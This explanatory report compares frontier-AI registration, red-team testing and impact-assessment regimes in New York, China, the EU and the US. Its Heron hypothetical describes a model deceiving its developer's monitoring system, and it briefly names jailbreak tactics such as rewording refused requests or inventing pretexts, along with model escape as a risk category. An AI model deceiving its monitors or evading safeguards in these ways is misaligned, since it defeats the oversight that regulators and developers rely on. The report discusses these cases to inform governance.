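# Registration, red-team testing and impact assessment as tools for governing frontier AI models

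## Three ways for a regulator to learn about a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A few companies train such models, and governments want to know what the models can do, preferably before the public gets them. Officials rely mainly on three tools. Registration puts a model, a service or its maker on an official record. In red-team testing, people or software act as adversaries and search for ways a model can fail or be misused. An impact assessment is a structured account of whom a system may affect, how badly, and what its makers or users will do about it.

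Registration, red-team testing and impact assessment all exist because the company that trains a model knows far more about it than the state does. A November 2026 Associated Press story, La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, made a comparison with car safety. The US road safety agency crashes cars into walls with dummies inside, analyses the damage, publishes the data and writes national standards. AI companies, by contrast, have shared details of their models with the US government largely by choice.

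A regulator who wants to examine an unreleased model has to get it from the company, whereas a crash-test laboratory can buy the car. The laboratory's staff also know in advance which injuries to look for, but nobody has a full list of what to look for in a frontier model, since dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, as the 2023 paper *Frontier AI Regulation* pointed out. The company's own knowledge therefore has gaps too, but it has the model, the training records and the staff. Brookings' *The AI regulatory toolbox* (2023) judged that the engineers who build a system are often by far the best placed to understand its harms.

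Simply telling companies to publish what they know has limited value. Brookings warned that loosely worded disclosure rules let companies pick the statistics that suit them. New York's legislators had a similar worry when they wrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the opening findings of the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, they noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not every developer gave the public enough consistent information. They therefore made disclosure compulsory and standardized its form.

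### What the law counts as a frontier model

"Among the most capable" is too vague for a statute, so legislators usually set the threshold by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. New York's threshold is 10^26 operations, which would take 20,000 chips about 58 days if each performed 10^15 operations a second. The total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which adjust a model after its main training run.

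*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, instead defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed threshold for compute. The definition includes agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human intervention) and robots built on frontier models. Capability is closer to what people worry about, but somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether the rule covers it. With a compute threshold, officials know early whom to ask, because a company can work out its compute from its budget before training starts. However, as training methods improve, a newer model below a fixed threshold can match an older one above it.

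The developer is the company or body that trains the model, not one that builds a product on it. A bank that buys a chatbot is not a developer, and the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises businesses that buying an ordinary AI application does not by itself bring them under the developer rules. New York also defines a large frontier developer as one whose revenue, combined with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Most of the heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers.

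Training produces weights, the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Many developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download, as the Chinese company Z.ai did with GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Government testers can examine such a model without the developer's cooperation. But the developer cannot recall the copies, and a user with enough skill can retrain a copy to remove its safeguards.

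### What each tool covers

Registration gives officials a list of the models or developers that exist and of who is responsible for them. A licence is official permission without which an activity is unlawful, and a licensing authority judges applicants and can turn them down. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the section of the RAISE Act on registration, resembles a licensing rule because it bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But it gives the state no ground for refusing a complete statement, and the daily penalty for going without one is $1,000. *Frontier AI Regulation* also distinguished the two, proposing registration and reporting to give regulators "visibility" and discussing licensing as one possible way of enforcing safety standards.

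Red-team testing shows how a model fails when someone is trying to make it fail. The testers reword a request that the model has refused, split it into innocent-looking parts or invent a pretext, and they change their approach as they learn. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which makes it useful for comparing models but a poor imitation of a persistent attacker. One recent benchmark, DualChem, which the company Scale AI developed with the US government's testing centre, consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported in October 2026 that the roughly 30 frontier models Scale tested were right about half the time, and the best about 67% of the time. Even when a model recognised a question as potentially dangerous, it usually answered anyway, which surprised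 the research lead. A red team could start from that finding and test how much dangerous detail the models will give.

Impact assessment turns from the model to the people around it: who could suffer harm, and how much. The term covers two rather different documents. An algorithmic impact assessment usually concerns a particular use, such as sorting applications for a public benefit. A catastrophic-risk assessment is a developer's judgement of whether its frontier model could contribute to mass casualties or very large damage. New York puts the bar at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

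- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

The organisation that builds or uses a system normally writes its own impact assessment. In an audit, an outsider examines the system or the paperwork. According to Brookings, the main strength of audits is that a regulator need not trust the developer's claims. Audits range from a reading of documents to a full technical inspection, and the more thorough ones require data scientists and computing facilities that many agencies lack. Unlike an assessment, which estimates what might happen, an incident report describes an event after it has happened.

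### The official bodies

Five public bodies do much of the work of running these tools or using what comes out of them.

- The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, receives the documents that providers submit under China's filing system, whose legal status is in dispute.
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.
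- The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) evaluates models for the US government from within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department.
- The UK AI Security Institute, a research body inside the British government, tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards.
- New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services, implements the RAISE Act.

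The American centre, originally called the US AI Safety Institute, has had three names. NIST (2025) announced plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The latest change followed an executive order in which President Trump renamed AI "super intelligence". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) described NASA's hurry to comply. By late October 2026 the centre had its present name, which is also the title of its official NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Documents from before that autumn use the old abbreviation, CAISI.

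### One model from training to release

Suppose a company called Larkfield begins training a model, Heron, in New York in the spring of 2027. Larkfield had revenue of $900 million the year before. It plans to use 9 × 10^25 operations for the main training run and another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The main run alone would fall short of New York's threshold, but the total, 1.1 × 10^26, exceeds it. Because the act also covers computing power that a company intends to use, Larkfield is a frontier developer from the start of training.

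Registration comes first. Larkfield submits a disclosure statement through [the state's online portal, which](#) 

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* described the office, DIGIT, at its launch. Larkfield's registration statement gives its business names, its addresses, everyone who owns 5% or more of the company, and three contact people. None of this is about its model, Heron, though DIGIT may require answers to further questions. The office learns which company is legally responsible and whom to call. It also publishes a list of registered developers, without their contact details.

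Larkfield's engineers start using Heron to write code months before any customer has access to the model. During this period, the state's only source of information about Heron is a confidential summary that Larkfield sends to DIGIT every three months, unless the office agrees to another schedule. The summary covers any assessment Larkfield has made of catastrophic risk from internal use.

Larkfield's own red team then tests Heron by attacking it, and the company also gives CAISI access to the model under a voluntary agreement. According to Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, developers often give the centre versions with reduced or no safeguards. Testing Heron this way shows what it can do, while testing the finished version shows how well its safeguards hold. Suppose Heron gives competent help with a cyberattack when its safeguards are removed,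 and the red team gets the same help from the finished version in 12 of 400 attempts. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden result, is then 3%.

The red team gives that 3% figure to the people writing the catastrophic-risk assessment, who have to decide what it means. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would have about a 95% chance of at least one success. The assessors must also consider how many people would try, how quickly Larkfield would notice and block them, and how much damage the help could do. They compare their conclusions with the thresholds in Larkfield's safety framework, and Larkfield then adds safeguards, delays the release or goes ahead. On or before release day, it publishes a transparency report summarising the assessment, its results and how far outside evaluators took part. It may redact trade secrets and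 security details if it explains the redactions as far as it safely can.

A city housing office then buys a product built on Heron to rank applications for flats. To write an algorithmic impact assessment, its staff need to know how often the product ranks applicants wrongly and which applicants are affected. Larkfield's report lists Heron's intended uses and restrictions, but its tests for cyberattacks and weapons provide almost no information about how the product treats applicants, so the housing office has to do its own testing.

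Six weeks after release, Larkfield discovers that Heron has deceived the company's monitoring system in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The deception happened outside any test designed to provoke it. The company has 72 hours to report the incident to DIGIT, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The red team now needs to reproduce the failure, and the assessors need to revise their estimate. If Larkfield substantially modifies Heron and deploys the new version, it must publish a new transparency report. If it had released Heron as an open-weight model, the faulty copies would remain in circulation.

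### Where the tools run into difficulty

Heron's path is tidier than the real one, partly because the institutions that collect the information often have an unclear position. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent leader at the time and had stopped publishing its research; its budget of $10 million a year was about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not publish it. A developer in Larkfield's place therefore could not look up what the federal government expected of it.

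Test standards are also fragmented. New York requires each large developer to set its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Two laboratories could test the same model, Heron, and report attack success rates of 3% and 95% if one counted single attempts and the other counted attackers with 100 tries each. The World Internet Conference examined 24 countries and found most of them weaker in technical evaluation and verification than in setting up institutions. It called for coordinated evaluations that produce comparable evidence.

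The third difficulty is that many assessments rest on benchmarks, whose credibility is weak. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so a high score may reflect familiarity with the questions. Scale kept DualChem's data private for this reason. Privacy does not ensure construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. A model that answers two-thirds of 600 chemistry questions correctly may or may not be able to guide a novice through making a weapon, which is the ability a regulator needs to know about.

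## Algorithm filing in China and its disputed legal status

China has the oldest and largest registration scheme for AI. Since March 2022, companies there have had to submit documents about certain algorithms to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Since August 2023, the requirement has also covered chatbots, image generators and other generative services offered to the public. In practice, officials test a generative service before it launches and can reject it, although the procedure's Chinese name, *bei'an* (filing), suggests that they only record what a company submits. Chinese lawyers disagree about whether this is still a filing or has become a licence, and the answer partly determines what a company can do after a refusal.

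### The rules and their trigger

The CAC and three other government bodies issued the first rules at the end of 2021, mainly to govern the algorithms that decide what people see online. The English translation, DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), lists five kinds of algorithm: those that generate content, personalise recommendations, rank and select items, filter search results, or make dispatching decisions. Under Article 24, only providers of services with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability must file, and they have ten working days after launch to do so. They also have ten working days to report a later change, and 20 to cancel the filing if they close the service.

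Rules on deep synthesis, the Chinese legal term for technology that generates or alters text, images, sound or video, took effect on 10 January 2023, according to Latham & Watkins' *中国人工智能监管新规* (2023). They extended the filing duty to "technical supporters", the companies that supply the technology behind another company's service. Digital Policy Alert's *Published Seventh CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List* recorded 487 new algorithms in the August 2024 batch of filings.

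The interim measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. The CAC's April draft had covered everything from development to public service. *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* (Kawashima, 2025) describes an abrupt turn by July towards rules that left more room for innovation. The final measures apply to services offered to the public in China, including foreign ones, but not to research or internal use that never reaches that public. Article 17 requires providers whose services have public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms under the 2021 rules.

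None of these rules defines that trigger. In *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, Xie and Zhao (2023), two lawyers at the firm Han Kun, looked for its meaning in a 2018 regulation on security assessments. The regulation lists forums, blogs, chat groups, public accounts, short video, live streaming and similar services, plus any other service that lets the public express opinions or can be used to mobilise people for a particular activity. In the lawyers' experience, the trigger is broad in practice, and a service may qualify simply because anyone can use it or because users can post comments. The trigger therefore depends on a service's audience rather than on training compute, so a modest chatbot with a public website can meet it while a far more capable model used only inside a laboratory does not.

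It is also unclear whether business customers count as "the public". In November 2026, the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal set out two competing views in *外资企业大模型落地中国*. One view is that the measures don't cover a service offered to a closed group of named companies for internal use only. The other is that a standard product sold to any company that wants it may count as public, as may a model that a business customer builds into something for its own users.

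### Three procedures that companies confuse

A generative product can involve up to three procedures, and Chinese companies themselves often mix them up.

| | Algorithm filing | Generative-service filing | Local registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | An algorithm used in an online service | A generative service, including the model behind it | An application or function that directly calls a filed model |
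| Who handles it | National or provincial CAC office | Provincial office, then national office | Local office |
| When | Within ten working days after launch, under the 2021 rules | Before launch, in practice | Before launch, in practice |
| Result | Filing number | Filing number | Online-service number |

One product can require both an algorithm filing and a generative-service filing, which lawyers call "dual filing". In *China Trends and Developments*, Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave the example of a product that generates text and also searches and ranks information. Its provider must make an algorithm filing for search and ranking and a generative-service filing for text generation.

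Local registration (*dengji*) is a lighter procedure for companies that build on a model somebody else has filed. The model developer's filing does not cover these companies' own products, though many of them assume it does. According to *企业AI备案了吗？*, on the legal site Mondaq, a product normally needs only registration if the company writes prompts or connects the model to its own documents. Substantial retraining that produces a model under the company's own control suggests that a full filing is needed. The published rules don't specify how much fine-tuning triggers that requirement. Among foreign companies, Mercedes-Benz uses a filed ByteDance model in its in-car assistant, while Siemens completed a separate filing for its own model, Xiaoyu, in December 2025, as Jincheng Tongda & Neal reported.

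A fourth procedure has a similar name but concerns the transfer of technology out of China, whereas the CAC's procedures concern services offered to people inside it. In October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies. ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had since registered to release models openly and license them abroad.

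### From the company to the national office

A company files an algorithm through the CAC's online system. It first submits information about itself. Once officials approve this, it can describe the algorithm and the products that use it. A guide from Guangzhou's Industry and Information Technology Bureau, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, lists four main documents: a signed undertaking, a statement of how the company manages algorithm security, a self-assessment report, and the text it proposes to publish. Under Article 25 of the 2021 rules, the office has 30 working days to accept complete papers or explain why it has not. Xie and Zhao found that filings usually took two to three months because offices often asked for corrections.

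A generative-service filing goes through two levels of government. The steps in the Guangzhou guide are:

1. The company asks its provincial CAC office for the filing form.
2. It assesses its own service, prepares the papers and sets up test accounts.
3. The provincial office reads the papers and tests the service for safety. If the service fails, the company changes the papers or the model and submits them again.
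4. The national CAC reviews the papers a second time and carries out its own technical review.
5. A service that passes gets a filing number. A company whose service fails at this stage has to file again.

The company must describe its training data, how its algorithm works and its system for reviewing content. It also submits its security assessment, user agreement, privacy policy, data-labelling rules, blocked-keyword list and test questions. Officials get one test account with the company's additional content controls and another without them. By comparing the two, they can see which answers the controls block and which the model itself avoids. Companies applying for local registration can leave out the security assessment report.

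According to Qian's *China's AI Landscape*, a study of more than 6,000 filing records up to November 2025, the whole process typically takes two to five months for a newly developed model. The CAC then adds the service to a public list. The provider must display the model's name and number prominently or on the product's details page so users can check them against the list.

### What the official count leaves out

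By 31 October 2026, companies had completed filings for 1,245 generative services and local registrations for 955 applications or functions, according to the CAC's November notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Companies added 133 services and 224 applications in September and October. The new services include three that run on mobile phones and one that simulates human interaction. Registrations are growing faster than filings. Mondaq counted 868 services and 530 applications at the end of April, so filings rose by about 43% in six months and registrations by about 80%.

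Neither total is a count of models or companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026) pointed out. One company can file several services, and one entry can cover several models. Qian found that DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which have different abilities, appeared as a single entry called "DeepSeek". Internal corporate systems, military research and services for users abroad do not appear at all.

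Local subsidies inflate the figures too. Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its reward for filing a model from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025, and dozens of cities pay between 500,000 and 5 million yuan per filing. These payments give companies a reason to file that is unrelated to progress in AI, and Qian warned against treating the number of entries as a measure of innovation. The list is even less useful as a count of frontier models, because its totals don't distinguish a hospital's question-answering assistant from a leading developer's main model.

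### Notice, record and licence

A company gives notice when it tells a government office what it is doing, and the office makes a record when it stores that information, which it may also publish. A licence lifts a legal ban for a particular applicant. Wang Youhai, a legal scholar, makes this distinction in *行政备案的实践类型与法治化路径* (2023), a study of Chinese administrative filing in general. On Wang's account, a filing duty obliges a company to hand over information but does not forbid the activity itself.

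Wang then sorted real filing schemes by whether the company files before or after it starts, and by whether officials check only that the papers are complete or judge their substance. In Wang's view, a filing does not become a licence if officials check only for completeness, whether before or after the start, or if they judge the substance afterwards and remove unsuitable companies from the market. But if officials judge the substance beforehand and nobody may start without their approval, Wang considers the scheme a licence under another name, which should either end or openly become a licence.

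The word *bei'an* (filing) alone does not show whether a scheme is in effect a licence. China's 2005 rules for non-commercial websites, the industry ministry's *非经营性互联网信息服务备案管理办法*, use the word and forbid anyone to run such a website without filing. The 2021 algorithm rules use it too, but contain no such ban for algorithms that need filing. Article 13 of the algorithm rules does require a permit for online news services, so the drafters used licensing language where they wanted a licence.

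An algorithm filing under the 2021 rules is a notice by Wang's two tests, because the service is already running and the office checks that the papers are complete. A generative-service filing looks like a licence, because officials test the service and the company waits for the result. The measures that created the generative-service filing duty did not clearly provide for such a review. Article 17 refers generative providers to the 2021 rules, which require filing within ten working days after launch.

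Enforcement in 2026 has made it harder to launch without clearance. In April the CAC began a national campaign against AI misuse, whose first phase prioritized services that had not completed a required filing or registration. Officials acted against more than 14,000 websites, applications and AI agents in that phase, though for various violations. ITHome's *苹果中国区 App Store 开发者平台新增 AIGC 合规入口* (2026) reported in November that Apple was asking developers of generative apps in mainland China for filing details and proof that they had completed a security assessment. New apps must provide these immediately, and existing apps by 31 January 2027. A developer without a filing number may therefore be unable to reach iPhone users there, even if no official has ordered it to stop.

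### Four readings of the filing duty

Liu Tianlong, a graduate student in AI law in Chongqing, reports in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* (2025) that scholars have classed algorithm filing as a licence, an official confirmation, a notice or a mere administrative fact. Most of the debate concerns the general idea of filing. Comparing the timing of filing under the 2021 rules with the practice for generative services tests each reading more concretely.

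Some scholars argue that filing amounts to a licence because an algorithm cannot enter the market without it. The 2021 text does not support this view, since a company can operate for ten working days before filing and the office must accept complete papers, neither of which is true of a licence. In practice, however, generative services cannot enter the market without filing. Liu rejects the licence reading, arguing that filing exists to collect information and that requiring approval before use would create a barrier to new technology. The second point is a reason not to want a licence, but officials may still have created one.

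A confirmation is an official finding that a right, status or fact exists, as when the state registers a marriage or land ownership. If filing is a confirmation, the number shows users that the state has recognised the provider. The ten working days are consistent with this view, because an official can confirm something that already exists. Liu objects that officials examine only the form of the papers and so cannot vouch for their contents. This is a good objection to treating algorithm filing as confirmation, but it is weaker for generative services, whose technical performance officials test. Even for those services, confirmation does not explain why a service has to wait. A marriage has no legal standing until the state registers it, but a chatbot can work before anyone files it, and the CAC's approval affects whether the public can use it.

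The 2021 timetable best fits a reading of filing as a notice. The company launches, then tells the office and gets a number if its papers are complete. Filing changes neither the company's rights nor its responsibility for any harm. Liu finds this reading too narrow, because filing also helps officials supervise algorithms and trace faults. But a notice can also support supervision, since Article 28 lets officials inspect an algorithm and order corrections whether or not the filing itself involved a judgement. The notice reading does not fit generative services, however, because their filing involves a technical test that a company can fail.

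Liu prefers to call filing an administrative fact, which in Chinese administrative law means something officials do, such as collecting and archiving documents, without aiming to change anyone's legal position. Any change comes later, for example when they fine a company. Wang had already rejected this view for filing in general, arguing that a filing duty comes from legal rules, binds the company and obliges it to keep meeting the requirements. Under the algorithm rules, for example, a provider must display its filing number and keep its information current. If it filed false papers, officials cancel the filing and, in serious cases, suspend updates to the service and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan.

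Describing filing as a "mere fact" is even harder to defend for a generative service, because a refusal can keep the product off the market. Liu's own call for strict review and firm approval in advance is also in tension with that description. Liu cites the ten-day rule in support of this proposal, although the ten days begin only once the service is running.

Algorithm filing under the 2021 rules is a notice that leads to a public record. Generative-service filing, by contrast, works as a licence, although its legal basis refers to the notice procedure.

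### What depends on the legal status

The legal status of filing affects how closely officials may examine a model. If filing is only a notice, officials who have received complete papers have no ground for asking whether the model is good enough. Under a licensing system they can ask, but applicants would then want to know the criteria and the deadline. Generative AI providers currently face the scrutiny of a licensing system with less certainty than a licensing law would normally give them. The Guangzhou guide sets no time limit for the two reviews. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, based partly on conversations with people who knew the process, described the procedures as "poorly formalized and constantly changing". According to Yin and colleagues, products that rely on foreign infrastructure tend to get a more cautious review.

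Wang argues that even an ordinary filing duty needs a basis in a law or a higher-level regulation, because ministries cannot add to people's obligations on their own authority. The CAC and other departments issued the 2021 rules and the 2023 measures themselves, but they can point to the Cybersecurity Law and other statutes that the 2021 rules name as their basis. They would need stronger statutory authority if they had come to use the duty to hand over information to keep products off the market.

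In December 2026, the Ministry of Public Security also rejected the idea that approval protects a company if its model later causes harm. Its cybersecurity bureau wrote that filing "is an admission procedure, not proof of security", in a statement covered by ITHome's *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026). That year, the bureau had inspected models and services that had already completed filing or registration. More than 60% of the companies had problems with the source, labelling or use of training data, and over 200 services had not carried out the cybersecurity protection that the law requires. Inspectors may have chosen companies they already suspected, so the share may not hold for all filed services. The inspections do show that a company can pass the CAC's review with serious faults in its data practices.

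The bureau's wording combines two of the legal readings. "Admission" implies a licence, but the company remains as fully responsible as if it had only given notice. A company that calls a filed model must also register and assess its own service, and cannot rely on the developer's number. Draft guidance that the National Data Administration published in November 2026 could soften this responsibility. According to 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026), an AI company that had complied with the law and taken reasonable precautions could ask for reduced liability, or none. Under such a rule, a filing could serve as evidence of compliance, though the company would still have to show that its precautions were reasonable.

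The legal label for filing matters most to a provider when the office refuses its application. The 2021 rules require the office to give reasons when papers are incomplete, but set out no appeal. Chinese courts have variously treated filings as administrative facts, confirmations and registrations. Wang argues that companies should be able to seek administrative review and go to court, because filing rules attach legal effects to what the office does. An office could answer that filing is merely an administrative fact and has no such effects. A company whose model failed would then be unable to contest the decision that kept it off the market, and could only change the model and apply again.

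### Criticisms and the case for filing

The most common complaint is that the trigger is vague. Liu notes that companies have to rely on the 2018 regulation for its meaning, which the government wrote for online forums and video platforms before today's chatbots existed. A company unsure whether it must file may do so unnecessarily, or launch without filing and face an enforcement campaign. But a precise list would have gone out of date quickly. The CAC could extend the old trigger to generative AI in 2023 without a new test, and by autumn 2026 it was reporting services on phones and services that imitate people as distinct types.

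Critics also find the public entries too thin to be useful. When the CAC released the first 30 algorithm filings in August 2022, most were one page long, with six short answers. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) quotes the entry for the list of trending searches on Weibo, a social media platform. According to the entry, Weibo adds a topic's popularity in searches, discussion and sharing, then multiplies the sum by an interaction rate. The entry doesn't give the weights or explain how Weibo measures each quantity, and an outsider could have guessed the formula. According to Liu, providers largely choose what to publish and tend to protect their trade secrets.

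The CAC collects more information than it publishes. Sheehan and Du inferred from screenshots in the system's user manual that companies had to name every training dataset and its source, state whether the algorithm used biometric or other personal information, and upload a security self-assessment. They found no sign that filing gave officials the underlying code. It is unclear whether officials could use the information they received. According to a report they cite, ByteDance employees in one meeting resorted to metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to the CAC.

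The duties of the reviewing office are also unclear. Liu points out that the rules do not settle whether a filing should excuse a company in advance or help officials assign blame afterwards. These purposes call for different documents, because assigning blame requires detailed records of who decided what and when, whereas excusing a company requires officials to judge its safeguards before launch. Another Chinese study, *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索*, found that filing offices did not fully perform their duties. It proposed an explicit duty to receive documents and check the procedure, clear notice of what a company must correct, and different standards of review for different classes of algorithm.

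Supporters of the system see some of this looseness as a strength. Liu defends filing as "agile governance", a repeating cycle in which companies report problems and officials revise the rules. A detailed statute would take longer to change. Sheehan and Du made the related argument that Chinese officials "didn't know what they didn't know" before the registry, and that even a rough picture of the important algorithms helped them work out what to ask for next. Later history supports this, since the CAC was collecting self-assessments and lists of datasets in 2022, and within a few years local offices were testing models with and without their content controls.

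Both defences assume that the filed records stay current, and for frontier models they largely do not. Article 24 requires providers to report changes to their filed information within ten working days, but Qian found that few developers had refiled when they updated their models and that version updates generally did not appear in the data. The CAC's notice for September and October 2026 lists 133 new services but only one change to an existing service's filed information. A developer can therefore replace the model behind a service with a much more capable one while the public entry stays the same.

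## Registers of frontier models in the United States and Europe

Registration rules in the United States and Europe cover different things from China's, which apply to algorithms and services. New York registers companies that train frontier models. The European Union requires companies to notify officials of the models themselves, and has a separate database for systems built for sensitive uses such as hiring. A proposed US federal rule would have covered training runs and the computing clusters used for them, but President Trump repealed the order behind it before the rule took effect.

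| | New York register | EU notification | EU database | Proposed US federal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What goes on record | A company | A general-purpose model | A system for a particular use | Training runs and computing clusters |
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations and over $500 million in revenue | More than 10^25 operations | A high-risk use listed in the AI Act | More than 10^26 operations, or a very large cluster |
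| Who receives it | DIGIT | European Commission | Mainly the Commission's database | Commerce Department |

A register of models goes out of date faster than a register of companies, because a company may change its models every few months but rarely changes its name or owners.

### New York's register of companies

DIGIT, the New York office that implements the RAISE Act, opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Large frontier developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. The act covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state, wherever the company has its headquarters. Accredited New York universities are exempt for academic research, as is Empire AI, a research computing consortium.

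A privately held company must list its current owners and those from the past five years in its registration statement. If the ultimate parent is publicly traded, the ownership threshold for listing rises from 5% to 50%, so a publicly traded company without a majority shareholder may have no owner to name. Companies renew their statements every two years, or sooner if a model changes hands or the reported information changes materially. Releasing a new model does not change any of the information that the statute lists, so a developer could release several between renewals without amending its entry.

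Both DIGIT and the Attorney General can impose penalties. After a hearing, DIGIT can impose $1,000 a day, including for a statement that remains false. That comes to $365,000 a year, or about 0.07% of revenue for the smallest company covered. The Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Under the act's text, published by the New York State Senate, these larger penalties apply when a developer fails to transmit a required document, which could include a registration statement. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November. According to The Paypers, a state spokesperson would not explain how New York would act against companies that failed to register.

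DIGIT got its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The state budgeted $10.4 million for computer systems and staff to carry out the act, according to the news site Finance.ua, and registered companies will share the operating costs. A new research centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million in donations and capital, will help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks.

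The act also lets DIGIT add questions to the statement and consider further reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency, so it might be able to turn the register of companies into a register of models without new legislation. However, the scheme faces federal opposition. In December 2025, Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

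### The European notification and database

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Systemic risk is, broadly, the risk of serious harm that could spread widely through the EU's market or society. Articles 51 and 52 require the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers allocate computing time well in advance, so they can know that they will cross the threshold, and the two weeks can start, before training ends.

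European officials can dispute the classification, whereas DIGIT only receives a statement. A developer may submit evidence that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can accept or reject it. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, after weighing its size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. It must publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

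The EU database records systems for uses the act lists as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. Providers register these systems before selling them, and public authorities register their own use of them. Entries for policing and migration go into a section closed to the public. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the start of the high-risk duties for most of these uses from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest.

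McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, a proposal from the research group Convergence Analysis, described this database as mainly a contact directory. That slightly understates its contents, since providers must also state a system's purpose and briefly describe its data and logic. But they do not have to name the general-purpose model the system is built on, so if a frontier model turned out to have a dangerous fault, officials could not search the database for every hiring or credit system that uses that model.

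### The federal rule that never took effect

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closest to a national register in the United States. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers would have told the government about their training activities, who held the model weights and what red-team tests had found. The reporting threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on genetic sequence data. McKernon and colleagues reported in September 2024 that no existing model met the general threshold.

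That month the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to put the order into effect. Companies would have reported every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months, so officials would have learned of a large training run before it began. McKernon and colleagues preferred updates twice a year because they thought quarterly reports would keep developers under constant pressure and add little safety information. This objection is weaker for planned training runs, since a company could start and finish a run between two half-yearly updates.

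Trump repealed the order in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. Hadfield (2026) observed in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that the United States had no registration scheme specifically for AI, although it had them for cars, pesticides and medical devices. New York has since created an AI registration scheme for companies, but there is still no federal register of frontier models.

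### A calculation on both sides of the line

A company can estimate its training compute from its plans, using a common approximation:

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes. For each token, training uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and the formula counts only these active ones.

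Suppose a company plans a model with 4 × 10^11 active parameters and 2 × 10^13 training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 operations

The result is nearly five times the EU threshold of 10^25 operations but less than half of New York's. Training would pass the EU threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens, roughly a fifth of the way through. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that this will happen, but it has nothing to register in New York.

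The company then uses another 6 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning. New York counts this later training, so the total becomes 1.08 × 10^26 and the model is a frontier model there. The company now needs a current registration statement if its revenue is high enough.

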